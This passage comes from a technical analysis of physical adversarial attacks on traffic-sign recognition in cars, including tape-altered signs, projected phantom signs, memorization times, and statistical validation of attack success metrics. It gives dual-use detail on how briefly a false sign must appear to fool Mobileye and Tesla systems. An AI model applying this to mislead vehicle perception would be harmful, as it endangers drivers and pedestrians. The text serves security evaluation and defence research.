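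Only about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. Those that did worked on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and in changing light. A score above 90% on one model therefore did not guarantee success on the car. The 40% also depends on the scoring rule. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a failure if the car showed no speed limit, although that is the goal of a hiding attack. They counted a sign as a success if it froze the recognition system for about a minute, as some did.

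The security company McAfee reported in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that one short piece of black tape made the Mobileye camera system in two 2016 Tesla models read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. When the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera did not seem vulnerable, though McAfee called its testing of that car "very limited".

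Neither demonstration shows how many frames a car needs before it shows a false sign. The altered sign was in view for the whole approach, and the camera may have misread it in every frame. At 70 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in about 1.5 seconds, so if the signs in the 2019 test became readable at 30 metres, the system needed at most about 1.5 seconds.

### How long a false image has to last

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, came closer to measuring the confirmation time. They projected ordinary pictures of signs and pedestrians, or inserted them briefly into a video on a digital billboard. A detector should recognise a clear picture of a stop sign in nearly every frame, so the shortest display time that fools the system is a rough upper limit on the time it needs to confirm a detection.

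*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2021) reports that a projected speed limit had to last only 0.1 seconds for the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera that owners add to an existing car, to show it. Shorter projections failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate. In a separate demonstration, a drone projected a sign onto a building, and the device displayed 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30 km/h.

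*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a 2020 Wired report, gives 0.42 seconds as the display time that reliably fooled a Tesla Model X, compared with an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device. In the billboard demonstration, the Tesla stopped in the road for a stop sign that appeared for half a second (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021, *Demo*). The sign filled nine frames of the advertisement, which is not a count of the frames the car's camera captured.

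The project page for *Phantom of the ADAS* instead reports that the Tesla stopped for a sign shown for 0.125 seconds. That figure may be the Mobileye result wrongly attributed to the Tesla, or it may come from a single success at a duration that usually failed, so 0.42 seconds is the safer estimate.

The next table converts these times into camera frames at 36 frames a second, the rate that *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) lists for a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The older Model X may have a different rate.

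| System | Time that was enough | Frames at 20 a second | Frames at 36 a second | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | 0.1 s | 2 | 3 or 4 | 1.3 m |
| Tesla Model X | 0.42 s | 8 | 15 | 5.6 m |
| Three cars in the memory experiment | 1 s (shortest time tested) | 20 | 36 | 13.4 m |

The Mobileye device may have accepted a sign after two or three frames, or even one. The figures don't show whether the detections had to be consecutive, and a system may need a different amount of time to issue a warning than to store a sign. Still, they suggest that very short memorization times, which favour appearing attacks, occur in practice.

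### The cost of asking for more confirmation

A manufacturer could block brief false signs by requiring more detections in a row. But this would also make real signs easier to hide, because the rule depends only on the sequence of detections and so applies to real and false signs alike.

The table below shows the chance that a car accepts a sign within 45 frames, assuming that detections are independent from frame to frame. At 30 miles per hour and 20 frames a second, a car approaching a sign travels roughly 30 metres in that time.

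| Detections needed in a row | Sign detected in 20% of frames | In 50% | In 80% | In 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.1 s) | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 (0.4 s) | 0.01% | 7% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 (1 s) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 7% | 77% |

Suppose an appearing attack makes the detector report a false sign in half of the frames. Raising the requirement from two detections to eight cuts the attack's success rate from near certainty to 7%. But it also helps hiding attacks. One that fools the detector in only 20% of frames practically never works when two detections are required, but succeeds on 12% of approaches when eight are required and on 93% when 20 are. With a requirement of 20, the car would also miss 23% of the signs it detects in 95% of frames, even without an attack. Detections cluster on a real road, which would weaken both effects.

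Stricter confirmation helps only if the detector detects false signs less consistently than real ones. DiffSign's speed limit sign, which was detected in 97.7% of sunny frames, would pass even the 20-detection rule on 94% of approaches.

Detections of real objects can flicker too. Feldman and colleagues recorded a parked car with the front camera of a Tesla and ran the video through several public detectors. The detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 when the car's emergency lights were off, but in three of them it repeatedly fell below 0.4 when the lights were flashing. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem. Tesla's own detector may behave differently, but a system that required a long unbroken run of detections could miss such a car.

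Defences that inspect the image involve a similar trade-off between stopping attacks and detecting real signs. Ma and colleagues tested three that look for adversarial patches. NutNet reduced DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. With NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but DiffSign succeeded 83% of the time.

Another option is to require agreement from a second sensor. The Tesla in the phantom tests had radar and ultrasonic sensors, yet it reacted to images without depth. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and trusts the camera when the sensors disagree. Nassi told Wired that a car would probably have some accidents if it ignored everything its other sensors didn't confirm. In the same article, Charlie Miller of the self-driving company Cruise replied that cars with lidar, which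 measures distance with lasers, had solved this problem.

Miller's answer is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto the road, because lidar would detect nobody there. It is less convincing for a printed poster like DiffSign's, because a real traffic sign is also a flat panel beside the road and a distance measurement alone would not distinguish the two.

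## Checking calculated measures against road tests

Wang and colleagues based SysHA and SysAA on the memory they had found in production cars, but calculated the published scores for public detectors. The comparison between their calculated and observed results is therefore too rough to confirm or refute the formulas.

### Calculated 12.6%, observed 6.67%

Against six unfamiliar detectors, the three hiding attacks had an average SysHA of 12.6%. On the road, they hid the sign in 6.67% of runs. Both figures are low, but the conditions behind them differ in almost every respect:

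| | Calculated average (12.6%) | Road average (6.67%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Six public detectors | Closed systems in four production cars |
| Signs | Stop sign | Stop sign and 25 mph speed limit |
| Models used to make the stickers | YOLOv2, YOLOv3 or YOLOv5, depending on the attack | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for every attack |
| Speed | 25 to 35 mph | 5 mph |
| Lasting memory | Assumed in every case | Found in three of the four cars |

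The road average also depends on which cars and signs it includes. The stickers worked in 2 of the 12 combinations with a stop sign (17%) and in none of the 18 with a speed limit sign. For C2's stop-sign function alone, they worked in 2 of 6 (33%). The calculated 12.6% falls between 0% and 33%, but so would many other predictions.

Thirty combinations are also too few to estimate the average precisely. With 2 successes in 30, the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 22%, so the road test is as compatible with a true rate of 1% or 20% as with the predicted 12.6%. The interval also assumes that the combinations are independent, but they share four cars and a dozen stickers. Researchers would need about 210 independent combinations to distinguish a true rate of 6.67% from the predicted 12.6% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

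The comparison is evidence against using the average per-frame rate to predict road-test results. The same attacks fooled the six detectors in 39.1% of frames, well above the interval. Memory of earlier detections in the cars would explain the gap, but so would production detectors that recognize altered signs better than the public ones do.

### Six times as many windows at 5 mph

The road test was much harder for hiding attacks than the conditions behind the calculated scores. A hiding attack has to succeed in every memorization window as the car approaches the sign. If a car detects a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorize it, the approach contains 2.2 windows at 30 miles per hour but 13.4 at 5 miles per hour.

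Wang and colleagues do not give scores for 5 miles per hour. Putting both speeds into their formula gives:

| Success rate in every bin | SysHA at 30 mph | SysHA at 5 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 0.009% |
| 80% | 61% | 5% |
| 90% | 79% | 24% |
| 95% | 89% | 50% |
| 99% | 98% | 87% |

At the speed of the road test, the printed attacks would have been unlikely to work even against the detectors they targeted. The score for Eykholt's attack on YOLOv2 falls from 15% at 30 miles per hour to about 0.001% at 5. Zhao's attack on YOLOv3 has the best published score, 45.1%, but its rates by distance imply at most about 12% at 5 miles per hour. A car that detects signs from farther away, or memorizes them faster, has even more windows in which to memorize a sign.

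For the same sticker and car at two speeds, the formula reduces to a relation that doesn't require the detection distance, the memorization time or the bin rates:

SysHA at speed v₂ = (SysHA at speed v₁)^(v₁/v₂)

If the formula is right, a sticker that hides a sign on 10% of approaches at 5 miles per hour should hide it on 68% at 30 miles per hour. The 28 failed combinations would then be only weak evidence that the stickers would also fail on these cars at ordinary road speeds.

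### Why two stickers worked every time

Two combinations nevertheless succeeded in all three runs at 5 miles per hour. At 13.4 windows per run, the two stickers together would have passed through about 80 windows without failing.

Success clearly depended on the combination. If the six successes had fallen at random among the 90 runs, the chance that they formed two complete sets of three would be about 1 in 1.4 million.

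Large differences between the cars' detectors could produce this pattern even if the windows were independent. With 13.4 windows, SysHA is below 10% when the success rate in each bin is below 84%, and above 90% when that rate is above 99.2%. A sticker would often give mixed results only if its rate fell between those two values. Two stickers may have fooled C2's detector almost every time, and the others much less often.

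Correlated windows could also produce it. If C2's detector doesn't recognise a particular printed sign at 25 metres, it may well not recognise it at 10 metres either, and the number of windows then hardly matters. *The missing link* describes a similar difference between causes of ordinary errors. When rain makes a detector misjudge an oncoming car's position, the errors in successive frames can be independent, but an error caused by the car's reflective surface recurs for as long as the surface is in view. A sticker is more like the reflective surface, because its pattern stays the same throughout the approach, although its size in the picture changes.

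Wang and colleagues could observe only the final display, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations. Driving past the same signs at a second speed could help distinguish them, because a hiding attack should succeed more often at higher speed if the windows are independent, whereas speed should make no difference if they are fully correlated.

### C1, C2 and the memory explanation

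Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization is a major reason for the low success rate on the road. If so, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool, because it dropped a stop sign from memory within 20 seconds. But all six attacks on C1 failed, and the stickers fooled only C2, which keeps both kinds of sign in memory.

This is a poor test of the explanation, because there are few cars and they differ in more than their memory. Functions with lasting memory made up 24 of the 30 combinations, so both successes would fall among them by chance 63% of the time. Among the 12 stop-sign combinations, both would fall on C2 by chance 23% of the time. C1's detector may also be better at reading altered signs.

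C1 may even have had enough memory for this particular test. A car at 5 miles per hour covers 30 metres in 13.4 seconds, and the shortest wait in the memory experiment was 20 seconds. If C1 had a memory of 15 seconds, it would have failed the memory experiment even though its memory lasted the whole approach.

The scoring rule could have had the same effect. A stop-sign attack failed if the car displayed the symbol before passing the sign. If the experimenters counted even a symbol that appeared and then disappeared, C1 needed only one successful detection to defeat the attack, as a car with lasting memory would.

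The memory experiment shows that C2, C3 and C4 keep a sign once they have stored it, but there is no evidence on whether these cars detected the altered signs during only part of the approach. If their detectors read a sign correctly in every frame, the cars would have displayed it without lasting memory, except for the brief memory needed to show a speed limit as the car passes the sign.

Researchers could find out by repeating the memory experiment with altered signs. They would park the car 25 metres away, show it the altered sign for one second, then hide the sign and drive past to see whether the car had stored it. Repeating this at several distances would measure the attack's success rate against the car's own detector in each window, without access to its software. The rates would be approximate, because the sign would grow in a moving car's view during that second.

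### What three identical results can establish

If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true success rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any rate above the limit, n failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The last column below uses the SysHA relation between speeds to convert each limit at 5 miles per hour to one at 30 miles per hour.

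| Runs, all failures | Upper limit at the tested speed | Same limit converted from 5 to 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 93% |
| 10 | 26% | 80% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 68% |
| 59 | 5% | 61% |

An attack that fails in all three runs could therefore still work more than half the time. For three successes in three runs, the lower limit on the success rate is 37%, so the two stickers that fooled C2 every time may be much less reliable than they seem.

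More runs at 5 miles per hour would also do little to rule out success at road speed, so researchers interested in road speed have to test at it. Even after 59 failures at 5 miles per hour, the formula gives an upper limit of 61% for the success rate at 30 miles per hour.

Wang and colleagues accept that some combinations might give mixed results with many more runs, such as over 30. They report that the overall 6.67% is statistically significant, but say that they can't calculate significance for each combination because its variance is zero. The usual approximate margin of error does break down here:

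margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the observed success rate p is 0% or 100%, the approximation wrongly gives a margin of zero, even after a single run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends exact intervals for rates near 0% or 100%. It notes that the lower limit is only 83.2% after 20 successes in 20 trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which estimates how often learned control software fails, uses exact intervals because they are valid for any number of independent runs.

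Pooling the 84 failed runs would give an upper limit of 3.5% on the success rate, but it assumes that this rate is the same for every sticker on every car, which the two successful combinations contradict.

Wang and colleagues stopped at three runs because 30 would have taken at least ten hours and the light would have changed completely by the end.

Researchers could avoid the change in light by spreading the 30 runs over ten afternoons, with three runs on each, all within the same range of brightness. These runs would also be closer to independent than 30 on one day, which would share the same weather and sign placement. *Physical AI* gives shared set-ups as one reason why robot trials may be correlated.

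### A protocol for validation

A proper validation would predict how often a particular printed sign fools a particular car, and then test that prediction on the road. The following protocol would do this:

1. Measure the detection distance d and the memorization time t on each car with an unaltered sign. For a car with lasting memory, park at different distances, show the sign briefly, hide it and drive past. The farthest distance at which the car stores the sign is d, and the shortest sufficient viewing time is t.
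2. Film the same printed sign that the car will later pass, from the position of the car's camera. Keep the result and distance for every frame, in order. Also show the altered sign to the parked car at several distances, to measure the success rates on its own detector.
3. Match the speed and light of the prediction, and test at two speeds or more on a closed track. Record the light in lux, because "sunny" is too vague. Wang and colleagues tested at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, while the sunny footage in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* was taken at about 18,000.
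4. Clear the car's memory after every run.
5. Include unaltered signs at every speed, mixed at random with the altered ones.
6. Fix the prediction, its margin of error and the number of runs before the first drive.
7. Use one set of cars and attacks to adjust the formula, and a different set to judge it.

The two measurements in step 2 separate two sources of error. A score based on a public detector can be wrong because the car's detector behaves differently or because the formula combines the windows incorrectly. Using the parked car's responses instead removes the first source of error.

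Step 6 matters because SysHA depends so strongly on t that researchers who chose t after seeing the road result could make the formula fit a wide range of outcomes.

The road test of the DiffSign posters did not meet this condition. Ma and colleagues did not calculate a SysAA for the cars beforehand, so the 97% success rate they measured did not test the formula.

The prediction needs a margin of error because a small sample of frames can largely determine it. In *The missing link*'s example of a stopped car, the detector missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. Because there were so few crowded frames, the upper limit on the miss rate was higher for crowded scenes (11.0%) than for uncrowded ones (6.7%). The resulting limit for a dangerous series of misses was about 180 times as high for crowded scenes, even though the detector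 did slightly better in those scenes.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a car detects unaltered signs from 30 metres away and needs one second to memorize them. In tests with the car parked, a sticker designed to prevent detection has these success rates, from the farthest 5-metre bin to the nearest: 100%, 100%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 95%.

The product of the six rates is 0.69. The exponent in SysHA is 0.37 at 30 miles per hour and 2.24 at 5 miles per hour, so the formula predicts success on 87% of approaches at the higher speed and 44% at the lower. If the windows were fully correlated, the sticker would succeed on 85% of approaches at either speed, which is its rate in the weakest bin. The researchers record both predictions before doing 30 runs at each speed.

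| Speed | Prediction, independent windows | Prediction, fully correlated windows | Successes in 30 runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 87% | 85% | 26 (87%) | 69% to 96% |
| 5 mph | 44% | 85% | 24 (80%) | 61% to 92% |

At 30 miles per hour, the result agrees with both predictions, so a test at that speed alone would seem to confirm SysHA. At 5 miles per hour, the result rules out the prediction of 44%. A 5-point error in the weakest bin would only move that prediction to between 38% and 50%, which is still below the interval. The researchers would conclude that SysHA underestimates this sticker's effect at low speed because it treats the windows as independent.

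Appearing attacks allow a second check. If windows are independent, these attacks should succeed less often at higher speed, because there are fewer windows in each approach. For a false sign that appears on 99% of approaches at 5 miles per hour, the formula predicts 54% at 30 miles per hour. Motion blur could also lower the success rate by making the detector miss both real and false signs, so the runs with unaltered signs have to cover both speeds.

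### Comparing predictions across cars

A single car and sticker can expose an error in the formula, but researchers need many pairs of predicted and observed results to show that it works in general. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculated how much a cheap test can contribute when some of its results are paired with real ones. With n paired tests, k additional cheap results and a correlation of ρ between the two kinds of result, the share of the variance that remains is:

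remaining variance = 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

In the driving data, the correlation between reconstructed scenes and real drives was above 0.9. For one measure, combining 138 real drives with simulation gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone. For a walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator barely reduced the number of real trials needed until the researchers fitted a correction to part of the data.

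With 30 road tests and 300 calculated scores, the formula gives a 74% reduction in variance if the correlation is 0.9, equivalent to having about 114 road tests. If the correlation is 0.07, the reduction is 0.4%. Nobody can assume a correlation of 0.9 for SysHA, particularly since Luo and colleagues measured distances on the road, while a car's display gives only a yes or no.

Researchers would also have to check that signs with a predicted success rate of about 40% fool the cars about 40% of the time. A high correlation would not show this, because a score that is always half the true rate correlates with it perfectly.

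SysHA should also predict the road-test results better than simpler measures, such as the average per-frame rate or the rate in the weakest bin. That comparison would take a lot of driving. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, estimates that distinguishing two correlations takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials, and recommends leaving such work to shared benchmarks.
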